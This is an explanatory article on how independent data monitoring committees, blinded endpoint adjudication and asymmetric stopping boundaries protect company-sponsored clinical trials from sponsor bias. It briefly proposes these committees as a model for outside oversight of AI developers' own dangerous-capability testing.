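# Independent data monitoring committees and blinded endpoint adjudication in company-sponsored trials, and their use as a model for AI developers' own testing

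## Why a drug company hands judgments in its own trial to outside committees

A clinical trial compares people who receive a treatment with similar people who do not. Drug companies run and pay for most of the trials that determine whether their own products go on sale. In these trials the company is the sponsor, the party that initiates the trial, takes responsibility for it and usually pays for it. In large trials of serious diseases, sponsors often hand two judgments to outside committees. A monitoring committee reviews the accumulating results by treatment group while the trial is running and advises the sponsor whether to continue. It is also called a data monitoring committee (DMC or IDMC) or a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). On an adjudication committee, also called a clinical events or endpoint committee, medical specialists decide whether each reported heart attack, stroke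 or death meets the trial's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received.

The sponsor has a lot of money at stake in both judgments, and both allow more discretion than an outsider might expect. A hypothetical trial shows how much discretion there is.

### An invented trial and its two weak points

Suppose a company has a pill that it hopes will prevent heart attacks. It enrols 6,000 patients at a few hundred hospitals and randomises them, which means a computer assigns each patient by chance to the pill or to a placebo, an identical-looking pill with no drug in it. With thousands of patients, the two groups will closely resemble each other in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference in health comes either from the pill or from luck. The trial is also blinded, which means neither the patients nor their doctors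 know who is taking what. A doctor who knew, and who believed in the pill, might look a little harder for heart attacks among the patients on placebo.

Before the first patient enrols, the company writes down the endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial has succeeded. In this trial, the endpoint is a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, whichever comes first. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (Seltzer, Turner and colleagues, 2015) describes this combination as the most widely used measure in cardiovascular trials.

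After three years, 240 patients on placebo and 200 on the pill have had an event. Each group has contributed about 9,000 patient-years, so the event rate was about 2.7 per 100 patient-years on placebo and 2.2 on the pill. Dividing the pill's rate by the placebo's gives the hazard ratio, 0.83, where 1 would mean no difference. Some of the gap could be due to chance, so statisticians attach a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of events. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly √(1/200 + 1/240), or 0.096, which gives an interval from 0.69 to 1.01. The interval includes 1, so by the usual standard the trial has not shown that the pill works.

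At the halfway point, an interim analysis (a comparison of the treatment groups while the trial is still running) shows 130 events on placebo and 90 on the pill, for a hazard ratio of 0.69 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.91. Each group will have 110 events in the second half, but nobody knows that yet. An executive who saw the halfway figures could stop the trial and announce a 31% reduction in risk. Stopping thresholds fixed in advance guard against that mistake, but not against less visible uses of the same knowledge, such as switching to whichever endpoint happens to be doing best.

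Something similar happened in 1990, in a trial of HA-1A, an antibody for severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The trial had an independent monitoring committee, and the sponsor was supposed to remain blinded. Midway through, the sponsor proposed a new analysis plan that moved the main endpoint from survival at 14 days to survival over 28 days and changed which patients would count in the main analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the plan.

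Susan Ellenberg and Jay Siegel, drawing on their work at the FDA, give the rest of the account in a chapter of DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006). Two of the sponsor's executives had met the monitoring committee and seen results for about two-thirds of the planned patients, analysed in several ways. At least one of them then approved the new plan. The sponsor maintained that the interim results had not influenced the changes, and the FDA found no evidence that this was untrue. It still could not trust the plan, because people who know how each candidate endpoint is doing cannot set that knowledge aside when choosing between them. FDA reviewers generally stay blinded to interim results for the same reason. The agency found no statistically significant benefit under either plan, and a larger trial failed to confirm that the drug worked.

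The second weak point is the count of events. If someone who knew the treatment codes reviewed the 200 events on the pill and decided that ten were not heart attacks, the final tally would change from 200 against 240 to 190 against 240. The hazard ratio would fall to 0.79, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.96, so ten decisions among 440 events would turn an inconclusive trial into a successful one. A reviewer who did not know the codes would tend to remove events from both groups in similar proportion, and the ratio would hardly change.

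One of the first large outcome trials that a drug company carried out, the Anturane Reinfarction Trial of the late 1970s, was undermined by how it classified deaths. It tested Anturane in more than 1,500 people who had recently had a heart attack, and its most striking result was 24 sudden deaths on placebo in the first six months against 6 on the drug. *Data Quality* (Temple, 2018), a talk by the FDA official who had examined the deaths, explains why that result did not hold up. The trial defined sudden deaths as those within 60 minutes of the first symptoms and those that nobody saw, unless a post-mortem showed a heart attack. Temple found numerous apparent misclassifications, nearly all in the drug's favour. For example, two patients each survived a repeat heart attack and then died, one 20 days later and the other 26. The trial recorded the patient on placebo as a sudden death and the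 patient on Anturane as a heart attack death.

When Temple had reviewed about half of the deaths, the count was 18 against 11. His audit is poor evidence of the true figure, because he worked alone, knew the treatments, and concentrated on the early sudden deaths, on which the company's claim rested. It is much better evidence that the category was too loosely defined to support any claim. The trial's analysis had also excluded nine patients as ineligible after they had died, eight of them on Anturane. Including them changes the cardiac deaths from 62 against 43, which was close to statistical significance, to 63 against 51, which was not. The FDA declined to approve the claim in 1980.

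The Anturane trial had review panels of distinguished academics, but the company did not state in its application who had made the final classification of each death or whether that person knew which treatment the patient had received. The remedy requires both outside experts and control over what each of them can see.

### Who sees the treatment codes

In the invented trial, the site investigator, the doctor who sees the patient at one of the hospitals, records what happens. The record goes into a database that the sponsor, or a contractor working for it, nearly always runs. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor in only one of them. So the company usually holds the data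 from the first day, but it does not have the list that links each patient to a treatment.

The randomisation list goes to the reporting statisticians, a group separate from the sponsor's trial team that prepares unblinded reports for the monitoring committee. Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees*, describe the procedure at their own company, Novo Nordisk. The company sends its raw data to an outside statistical firm, which also has access to the randomisation codes. The firm combines the two, draws up tables by treatment group and delivers them to the monitoring committee through a secure system. The company's staff leave before the committee discusses the tables. They then receive its recommendation to continue, modify or stop the trial, and the company makes the decision.

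Using a separate group of statisticians costs money, and Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, concedes that they may know the study less well than the statistician who designed it. A trial of the clot-dissolving drug t-PA for stroke, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, shows the problem a separate group can prevent. Its statistician both prepared the interim reports and helped run the study. When the study's leaders wanted to swap the main and secondary endpoints, the same statistician presented the proposal to the FDA, explaining that blinded colleagues had thought of it. The FDA would accept the new endpoint only for patients who enrolled after the change, so the study became two consecutive parts, both of which showed a benefit. Ellenberg and Siegel thought the statistician's knowledge of the interim results could well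 have shaped the proposal inadvertently, which is harder to disprove than deliberate manipulation.

Suspected events go to a separate committee, which judges what they were. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* describes a typical case, the trials of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Site investigators reported possible heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events on a special form. Staff also searched the trial databases for terms that might point to an unreported event. Finding events, before anyone judges what they were, is called ascertainment. A committee at Duke University then judged every case by criteria written beforehand, without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

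Seltzer and colleagues recommend that each adjudicator vote alone, so that a dominant colleague cannot sway the others, and that a majority settle most disagreements. They also advise adjudicating cases as they occur, because a hospital may be unable to supply a missing record years later. The verdict goes back into the sponsor's database and confirms or replaces the investigator's diagnosis in the analysis.

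| Who | What reaches them | Do they have the treatment codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Site investigators | Their own patients and those patients' records | No |
| Sponsor's trial team | The whole database, with the groups pooled | Not until the trial ends |
| Reporting statisticians | The whole database and the code list | Yes |
| Monitoring committee | Results by treatment group | Yes |
| Adjudication committee | A file on each suspected event | No |

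After the last patient finishes, the sponsor closes the database. Its own statisticians then receive the treatment codes and run the analysis they had committed to, and the results go to regulators and a medical journal.

The last two rows of the table show why the committees cannot share members. Monitoring is much worse, if it is possible at all, without the codes that show which patients received the drug. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) reports an expert panel's consensus that keeping a monitoring committee blinded could endanger patients, because its members have to weigh a drug's harms against its benefits as both emerge. An adjudicator needs to stay blinded, because someone who had just read tables showing more strokes among patients on the drug, perhaps with the individual cases listed, could no longer judge the next stroke file without bias. Novo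 Nordisk therefore bars members of its monitoring committees from its adjudication committees.

The case for an adjudication committee is weaker when the blinding holds, because the investigators at the hospitals already judge events without knowing the treatment. Participants at a 2013 meeting co-sponsored by the FDA saw no convincing evidence that adjudication adds much in blinded trials run by cardiologists, at least for the standard combination of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Seltzer and colleagues, who wrote up the meeting, recommend adjudication for trials whose investigators are not heart specialists, and say it may be worthwhile where the treatment is open or its effects give it away. Blinding at the hospitals does not replace a monitoring committee, because somebody still has to look at the results by group while patients are taking the drug.

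### From government trials to company trials

In the earliest randomised trials, Ellenberg writes, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee would watch the results, which were often widely known, and it was not uncommon to stop a trial as soon as a difference looked statistically significant.

The monitoring committee grew out of the Coronary Drug Project, which the US National Heart Institute launched in the mid-1960s to compare five cholesterol- and fat-lowering drugs with placebo in 8,341 people who had survived a heart attack. The institute was unsure how to organise a study with 53 clinical sites, so in 1967 it commissioned advice from a group led by Bernard Greenberg. In the Greenberg Report, the group called a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial "almost essential", and asked for a mechanism to end a trial early if the accumulating data had already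 answered its question. Halperin, DeMets and Ware (1990), in *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, credit the report's call for periodic review with prompting much of the statistical work on repeated looks at trial data.

Until 1968 the project's own investigators continued to see the results as they accumulated. In April of that year its Policy Board recommended ending the practice and setting up a Safety Monitoring Committee to review the data instead. The new committee was barely independent by present standards. DeMets and colleagues list its first members as staff of the institute and of the data centre, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the head of the laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one statistician from outside the study. But the change did establish that the doctors treating the patients should not know which drug was doing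 better.

The institute used the idea in its later multicentre trials, other government institutes followed, and it spread to industry. The AIDS epidemic increased the FDA's interest, because stopping trials early could give patients faster access to drugs but could also release premature results. The agency first mentioned monitoring committees in a 1988 guideline, held a workshop on interim monitoring in company trials in 1993, issued full guidance in 2006 and published a newer draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in 2024. The need for adjudication grew as endpoints changed. In the 1980s trials commonly counted deaths, which leave little room for dispute. In the 1990s they began to count repeat heart attacks as well, and Kenneth Mahaffey, a cardiologist quoted by Duke Health, said that up to about 20% of these are not obvious.

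A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, run dangerous capability tests before releasing a model and sometimes during its training. These tests measure whether the model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Outside testers take part in some of this work, but for the most part the developer chooses the tests, monitors the results as they come in, decides whether a borderline answer counts as a success, and judges whether the overall results call for stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Like a drug company, the developer has a financial stake in these judgments.

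## How monitoring committees are composed and how they work in practice

US regulations require a monitoring committee only in trials of emergency treatments that enrol people who cannot give consent, such as patients whose hearts have stopped. A federal rule, 21 CFR 50.24, allows these trials if they meet certain conditions, including having an independent monitoring committee and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee that oversees research at a hospital or university. In other trials the sponsor must still monitor patients' safety, but it can decide whether to use a committee.

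Most of the rules about committees are guidance, which sponsors may depart from. Sponsors have a commercial reason to stay close to it, because the regulator may not trust the results of a trial that departs far from it.

### What regulators recommend

The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is still the agency's official position. The FDA drafted a replacement in February 2024, but in July 2026 it still described that draft as neither final nor in effect, and in September it still listed the 2006 text as final.

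The two texts differ most on how many trials need a committee. In 2006 the FDA recommended one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or major illness. It advised against one in most other trials, because a committee takes resources and complicates administration. In the draft, it strongly recommends a committee wherever participants risk death or serious illness, and suggests that one may also help in fields where researchers have little experience. *How to Run DMC?* (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, 2024), a law firm's blog post comparing the two texts, found that the agency had removed most of its advice on when not to use a committee, including its advice on early-phase trials. The FDA notes that companies already use committees in trials of modest size, in early trials for serious diseases, and sometimes to oversee every trial of a product.

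The case for a committee depends partly on which harms the drug might cause. Some reactions, such as agranulocytosis (a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection), are so distinctive that a single case suggests the drug is responsible. But elderly patients with diabetes have heart attacks even without the drug. To find out whether it is causing extra ones, someone with access to the treatment codes has to compare the treatment groups.

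The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar view of which trials need a committee. Its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005) recommends one for most trials in life-threatening diseases, and suggests considering one when the participants are children or there is already reason to suspect that the treatment is harmful. It also warns that a committee can be counterproductive. Preparing for a meeting can take weeks, and a short trial may be over by then. The agency later added a question-and-answer document, *Data Monitoring Committees issues*, which covers early-phase trials and who is responsible for carrying out a committee's decisions. Teerenstra (2025), a member of the agency's biostatistics working party, says the agency adopted this document in September 2020 and reports that a group of inspectors plans to revise the 2005 guideline.

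Regulators and drug companies from many countries agree common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its latest guideline on good clinical practice, E6(R3), dates from January 2025 and took effect in the European Union that July (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*). The guideline is weaker than either regulator's guidance on whether to have a monitoring committee, since a sponsor only "may consider" one. If the sponsor sets one up, the ICH expects relevant expertise, written procedures, a record of decisions and "managed conflicts of interest", which is looser than requiring no conflicts.

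The FDA and EMA texts are more specific, and they disagree on several points:

| | FDA, 2006 | FDA draft, 2024 | EMA, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' financial ties | No ongoing relationship with the sponsor | No ongoing relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors | No financial interest in the outcome |
| Members who also serve on a rival company's committee | Disclosure | A procedure in the charter for considering it | To be avoided if both trials are in the same disease area |
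| Interim reports by the sponsor's own statistician | Discouraged, but possible with safeguards | Outside statistician preferred | Possible, with written safeguards |
| Sponsor's staff in closed sessions | Discouraged; if they attend, members should be able to meet alone | Only members and the reporting statistician attend | Left to the committee's written procedures |

The FDA's draft is not quite consistent about committee members' ties to competitors. Read literally, its ban on ongoing financial relationships with competitors would exclude anyone a competitor pays to sit on a monitoring committee. But the agency also asks for a procedure to consider such service, so it presumably does not intend to ban it outright.

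### Choosing the members

A committee can have as few as three members. Most have several doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one biostatistician who understands repeated analysis of trial data. *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative*, from a public-private partnership that aims to improve trials, also recommends a chair with experience of both trials and monitoring. The FDA suggests including an ethicist when the risks are unusually high.

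In 2006 the FDA also suggested including someone with the disease or a close relative of such a person. It advised against choosing a trial participant, because someone who knew the interim results might stop taking the treatment as instructed. Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that the draft omits this suggestion, along with the advice on the number of members and on representing different ethnic groups and both sexes.

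The sponsor pays the members and usually appoints them, either alone or with the trial's steering committee (the investigators, outside experts and sponsor's staff who direct the study). Because of these ties, the FDA described independence as a continuum in 2006 and wrote that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor". The agency's draft omits that passage and treats independence as established when members have no other role in the trial and no significant connection with the sponsor apart from their pay for serving. This definition is clearer, but it doesn't address the sponsor's choice of members, which may matter more than their pay.

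Regulators also want sponsors to keep several kinds of people off the committee even if they have no money at stake. The trial's own investigators should not serve, because a doctor who knew the early results might recruit different patients or watch some of them more closely. The EMA counts planned authorship of the trial's publications as a conflict. The FDA regards anyone with strong views on the treatments under comparison as having an intellectual conflict of interest. In 2006 it said such people might not be the best choice, and in the draft it calls them usually inappropriate.

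These tests have two weaknesses. First, the financial rule in both FDA texts covers *ongoing* relationships, so a consultant whose contract with the company ended last year would pass it. A broader test in the draft, which covers any relationship that could influence a member's objectivity or appear to, might still exclude that person. Second, the FDA leaves the vetting to the sponsor, so the company that wants the drug to succeed decides whether the experts it has chosen are sufficiently independent.

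### From the first meeting to the closed session

Ideally the committee meets before the first patient enrols. Members review the protocol (the written plan of the trial), the consent form and the plan for stopping early, and they can ask for changes. They also agree with the sponsor on a charter that sets out the committee's procedures. Either side may write the first draft, and the FDA may ask to see the charter before any interim analysis. Like an endpoint fixed in advance, a charter lets outsiders check that nobody changed the rules after seeing how the drug was doing. The FDA has observed charters becoming longer and more detailed, while the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative recommends concise and flexible ones.

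Later meetings may be needed only once a year, but some trials need them more often, depending on how fast patients enrol, how quickly events occur and how risky the treatments are. A meeting usually begins with an open session, which the sponsor's representatives and the lead investigators can attend. They discuss recruitment, dropouts, late data and patients who should not have been enrolled, using data pooled across the treatment groups. The sponsor can also report outside news, such as the results of a similar trial.

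Everyone except the members and the reporting statistician then leaves before the closed session, in which the committee sees deaths, serious side effects and endpoint events by treatment group. Reports often label the groups A and B, and members receive the key separately, so that a lost report does not immediately reveal which group is which. The FDA advises against withholding the key from the committee. Without it, whenever a side effect would identify the drug, the statistician would have to label the groups differently for harms and benefits, and members could not match the two.

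The monitoring committee also checks how complete and recent its data are and how often the adjudication committee agrees with the hospitals' diagnoses. If adjudication runs months behind, the monitoring committee may see an incomplete count of heart attacks while patients continue to take the drug.

In 2006 the FDA acknowledged that some sponsors let their own staff into closed sessions. It saw a reason for this, since the staff might know why a measurement was unreliable or what had happened in other studies of the drug. But it advised that the committee should then be able to hold a members-only executive session. It also noted that a sponsor that does not know the interim results is less likely to run into trouble under securities law, which restricts trading on inside information.

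The statistician who prepares the interim reports is harder to separate from the people running the trial. Traditionally, the trial's main statistician also prepared these reports, and the FDA wrote in 2006 that this had mostly worked well. But it created a risk in the t-PA stroke trial, when the study's leaders wanted to change the endpoint and their statistician already knew the interim results. The FDA warned that even a facial expression can reveal such knowledge.

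The FDA said the sponsor could either give the interim analysis to another statistician or have the main statistician keep it and stop managing the trial. In the draft, the FDA more firmly favours a statistician outside both the sponsor and the committee. But a contractor still depends on the sponsor for work, as the agency conceded in 2006. The EMA is also concerned about contractors that prepare the interim reports and later analyse the final results.

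An outside statistician who only fills in the sponsor's tables would be of limited use, because the sponsor often proposes the template for these reports, and the template reflects what the sponsor expects to go wrong. In both texts, the FDA asks that the statistician have enough time, data and knowledge of the trial to run the further analyses the committee requests.

Companies sometimes want interim results for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory or start another trial. In 2006 the FDA advised against obtaining them for this purpose, but suggested precautions for a company with a compelling need. The company should talk to the agency first and put its questions in writing, preferably as yes-or-no questions. Only employees who need the answer should receive it, and they should take no further part in managing the trial. The company still learns something from a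 yes or no, so these precautions reduce the harm but don't eliminate it.

### What the sponsor can do with a recommendation

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial unchanged, and the report to the sponsor may be a single sentence. The committee can also recommend stopping the trial, suspending enrolment or treatment until it has resolved some uncertainty, or continuing with changes, such as a lower dose, the exclusion of patients who seem to be at particular risk, or a new warning in the consent form. It should not redesign the trial based on results that only it has seen. For example, when news from outside the trial suggests a new endpoint, the FDA wants people who are still blinded to propose the change.

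When a committee recommends changing or stopping a trial, the sponsor needs to know why. But each figure the sponsor sees makes it harder to run the trial impartially if the trial continues. The FDA therefore advises the committee to give the sponsor only the minimum information needed for a reasonable decision.

The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation. The EMA says the sponsor is "free to neglect" a recommendation in whole or in part, because the sponsor and the investigators are responsible for the trial and cannot transfer that responsibility to a committee. The FDA wrote in 2006 that it would rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which way to decide.

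A sponsor that rejects a safety recommendation still has legal duties. If the committee has found that serious and unexpected side effects are more common in patients on the drug, the sponsor must investigate whether the finding is reportable. If it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility the drug was responsible, it must tell the FDA and all the trial's investigators. The FDA also recommends, but does not require, that sponsors report every safety recommendation, even when the side effects are not serious. IRBs may also act on a committee's recommendation to protect the patients they oversee, but they depend on the sponsor or the investigators to tell them about it. Much of this protection depends on the company's own judgement of the evidence, which is likely to be what it and the committee disagree about.

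The FDA does not set out a procedure for settling such a disagreement in either text. One possible remedy is a mediator, an outside expert whom the two sides name before the trial begins and either can call in. The mediator would have to see the unblinded results and reach a view quickly, because patients would be taking the drug in the meantime. If the sponsor alone chose the mediator, the old problem would return. A mediator could probably only advise as long as the sponsor remains responsible for the trial, but the sponsor would find it harder to defend overruling two independent opinions than one.

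The contract between members and sponsor matters most in a dispute of this kind. The ICH now expects sponsors to document their agreements with monitoring and adjudication committees before work starts. According to ACRP's *ICH E6(R2) to ICH E6(R3) Comparison* (2025), a professional association's summary, the previous version of that section covered only investigators and their institutions. The FDA suggests putting members' duty of confidentiality into a written agreement.

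Members also have reason to ask for indemnity, a promise that the sponsor will cover their costs if they are sued over their work. They may face a lawsuit if they recommend stopping a trial and the company loses its product, or if they recommend continuing and patients stay on a harmful drug. Neither FDA text mentions indemnity for members. The ICH guideline has a section on insurance and indemnification, but ACRP's summary describes it as covering participants and investigators. Protection probably depends on what each member negotiates with the sponsor, and members without it have a personal reason to avoid controversial recommendations.

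### What members and sponsors report

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative surveyed 143 people online about how committees work in practice: 76 committee members, 52 people at sponsors who help organise committees, and 15 representatives of the statistical centres that analyse the data. It also held focus groups with 42 people, including patients, regulators, IRB representatives and sponsors from industry, government and non-profit organisations.

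The members reported that they could work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. Participants saw the committee's main job as representing the interests of the people in the trial, and thought it needed unblinded data to do that. They disagreed about which trials need a committee, and some thought sponsors used committees too often. Of the 72 members who answered the question about training, only 6 had received any, and 68 did not know of a training programme.

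Sponsors were found to accept nearly all recommendations, but most recommendations are to continue the trial, which is usually what the sponsor wants. If 95 of 100 recommendations were to continue unchanged and five were to stop or make a major change, a sponsor could reject two of those five and still have accepted 98% of the total. The acceptance rate for unwelcome recommendations alone would be more useful than the overall rate.

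Members' reports of their own independence have a similar limitation. People are poor judges of whether a fee or a long acquaintance has influenced them, and a member who hopes for another appointment has little reason to complain. Members without training may also not know how much contact with a sponsor is normal. A better test than surveying current members would be to give the same interim results to experts with and without ties to the company and compare their recommendations.

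There is also little survey evidence on who else sees the interim results. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, a review of 162 articles, found six surveys of monitoring practice. All six asked at least one relevant question, but none focused on whether committees share results with outsiders during a trial, and only four reported numerical findings. Some sampled government-funded research, and one covered the statistical centres of 12 American cancer research groups in 1993. Such surveys reveal little about how often a drug company's staff attend closed sessions today, or how many committee members have worked for the company whose trial they are monitoring. Auditors could answer the first question from attendance records and the second from members' declarations of interest.

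### Independence and expertise

The people who know most about a new heart drug have usually studied similar drugs, and companies pay for much of that research. The FDA said in 2006, and repeats in the draft, that too narrow a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. An inexperienced committee may miss a real danger or stop a useful trial because of a chance difference.

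One argument for stricter selection is that the sponsor controls appointments. A company can get a sympathetic committee without bribing anyone, by choosing experts known to be patient with early signs of harm and inviting them back if it likes how they behave. Rules about shareholdings and consulting contracts don't prevent this. Regulators could prevent it if they vetted the sponsor's nominees and had the power to refuse them. If they did this before the trial began, there would be no interim results to see, so the vetting would not compromise the FDA's own blinding.

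The FDA's draft contains some of what such a system would need. The agency can already ask for the charter in advance, and under the draft the charter would include the criteria and reasons for selecting members and a procedure for telling the FDA when someone joins or leaves. Tobolowsky and colleagues think that this and similar changes may mean the agency intends to be more involved with committees, but none of the changes would give it a veto over members. A veto would add to the agency's work, and the FDA could find it awkward to criticise a trial after approving the people who monitored it.

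The main objection to stricter rules is that qualified people are already scarce. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative concluded that demand for members appears to exceed supply. Banning past consultants, people with firm opinions and anyone on a rival's committee would shrink the pool further, and might leave almost nobody for trials in a rare disease.

The objection is strongest for specialists in small fields and weaker for biostatisticians and chairs, whose skills carry over from one disease to another. Some of the shortage is probably due to the lack of training that the survey found. The Initiative proposes courses, apprenticeships and mentoring by experienced members. If these produced more candidates, sponsors could follow stricter rules without lowering the standard of their committees.

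Committees can also get some of the expertise they need from people who don't vote. In 2006 the FDA suggested combining independent members who know the disease well with open sessions in which the sponsor's staff explain the drug and the trial. This works for questions that anyone could have asked at the start, but less well once the members have seen a worrying pattern. Their questions can then reveal part of what they saw, for example if they suddenly ask the company for everything it knows about the drug's effects on the liver.

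## Stopping rules that demand less evidence for harm than for benefit

When a monitoring committee compares the treatment groups in a closed session, one group nearly always has more deaths or heart attacks than the other. The committee has to decide whether chance could explain the difference, and its members will judge that more fairly if they agreed on a standard before seeing any results. The trial's plan therefore usually sets a stopping boundary, which defines how strong the interim evidence must be for the committee to recommend stopping.

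A trial can have different stopping boundaries for benefit and harm. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) reviewed trials in which the treatment seemed to be doing harm, and thought that most committees accept somewhat weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Fewer trials than they would have liked had this asymmetry in their formal boundaries.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Boundaries are thresholds for the z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. In the invented trial described earlier, the logarithm of the final hazard ratio was −0.18 and its standard error was 0.096, so the z-score was 1.90, counting scores in the drug's favour as positive. In a trial with a single analysis, the usual threshold is 1.96 in either direction. A drug with no effect would pass it by chance in 5% of trials, half of them falsely suggesting benefit and half harm.

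If the committee applies that threshold at every meeting, a useless drug gets several chances to pass it. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, puts the risk of a false positive at 8.3% for two evenly spaced looks, 14.2% for five and 19.3% for ten. Five unrelated tests would give 22.6%. The risk is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. (DeMets and colleagues give "nearly 19%" for five looks, but that is the figure for ten.)

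### The main boundaries

In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed raising the threshold by the same amount at every look. With five looks, a z-score threshold of 2.41 keeps the total risk of a false positive at 2.5% in each direction. Because the last threshold is also 2.41, a trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails, although it would have succeeded if nobody had looked early. According to SISCER, Pocock himself recommends against the method.

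The Haybittle-Peto boundary is older and simpler. In its original form, the z-score had to reach 3 at any interim look and 1.96 at the end. A more exact version allows a 0.1% risk of a false positive at each interim look and leaves the rest for the final analysis. With five looks, that leaves 2.5% − 4 × 0.1%, or 2.1%. This works even if the committee meets at irregular intervals, but the threshold drops abruptly at the end. A z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop the trial, yet 2.1 at the fifth would count as success.

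O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary falls gradually. The threshold at look *i* is a constant divided by √*i*, and the constant is 4.56 for five looks. It is the steepest boundary that avoids the Haybittle-Peto inconsistency, because a trial can't cross it for the first time on evidence that has weakened overall since the last look.

| Look | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
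| 1 | 2.41 | 3.09 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.09 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 3.09 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.03 | 2.04 |

The invented trial's z-score at the halfway point is 2.68. With one interim look and one final analysis, Pocock's threshold is 2.18, so the trial would have stopped early for benefit. O'Brien and Fleming's halfway threshold is 2.80, so under their boundary the trial would have continued to its final z-score of 1.90, which falls short of their final threshold.

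Interim looks also increase the number of patients a trial needs to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. In SISCER's example, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without interim analyses needs 168 with four looks and an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary, or 195 with a Pocock type.

Both methods assume evenly spaced looks, but committees meet on dates in a calendar and patients have heart attacks at unpredictable times. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by treating the permitted risk of a false positive, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget that the trial spends as evidence accumulates. The most popular schedule for a 2.5% budget is

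α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.241/√t)]

where *t* is the fraction of the planned events that have occurred and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The schedule spends almost nothing early on and reaches 2.5% when *t* is 1. A schedule that resembles Pocock's is α(t) = 0.025 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t], which spends the budget much faster.

For example, suppose a trial plans its final analysis after 200 deaths and the committee first meets after 58. Then *t* is 0.29, and the schedule allows only a 0.003% chance of crossing the threshold, which sets it at 4.00. If the next meeting comes after 110 deaths, the cumulative limit is 0.25%. The statistician sets the second threshold at 2.81 so that the total chance of crossing at either meeting equals that limit. The threshold at the final analysis is 1.97.

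The committee need not fix the number of meetings in advance, but the method assumes that interim results do not affect when it meets. Sometimes they do, as in a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone, where the committee met more often as deaths on the drug mounted. Extra looks at the data prompted by such results make a false alarm a little more likely, but few people would want a committee to delay a meeting when it is worried about harm.

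### The same evidence, two decisions

Suppose a trial has five evenly spaced looks, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for benefit and a Pocock boundary for harm. It plans for 440 events, and 176 have occurred by the second look. If 71 of them were in the drug group and 105 in the placebo group, the z-score is about 2.5. The threshold for benefit is 3.23, so the trial continues. If the numbers were reversed, the z-score would be about −2.5, which is past the harm threshold of −2.41, and the committee would have grounds to recommend stopping.

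If the drug has no effect, each boundary carries a 2.5% risk of a false positive over the whole trial, but more of the harm boundary's risk comes early. By the second look, the risk of a false claim of benefit is about 0.06%, while the risk of a false alarm about harm is about 1.4%, more than 20 times as high.

At the fourth and fifth looks, harm requires more evidence than benefit, because the Pocock threshold of 2.41 is higher than the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds of 2.28 and 2.04. Raising the allowed chance of wrongly finding harm to 5% lowers the Pocock threshold to 2.12, which is below the benefit threshold at every look but the last. A drug with no effect would then have a 5% chance of being found harmful, in addition to its 2.5% chance of being found beneficial.

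If a trial stops early for a benefit that isn't real, doctors may prescribe a useless drug for years, exposing patients to its side effects, and may be unwilling to give patients placebo in a second trial. If the trial instead stops for a harm that isn't real, the company loses its investment and patients lose any benefit the drug might have had.

### Reasons for asymmetry, and the danger of stopping too easily

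The ethical case for requiring less evidence of harm rests on the participants, who have volunteered for an experiment and may be healthy. There is also little to gain from proving that a new drug is harmful, because if it clearly doesn't help, doctors won't use it whether it is harmful or merely useless. DeMets and colleagues describe a trial of the drug enalapril, given by injection after a heart attack, in which 11.0% of patients on the drug and 10.2% on placebo died within six months. The difference was far from statistically significant, but the results ruled out a benefit. The committee recommended stopping because the treatment was not yet routine and more data would not have helped any patient.

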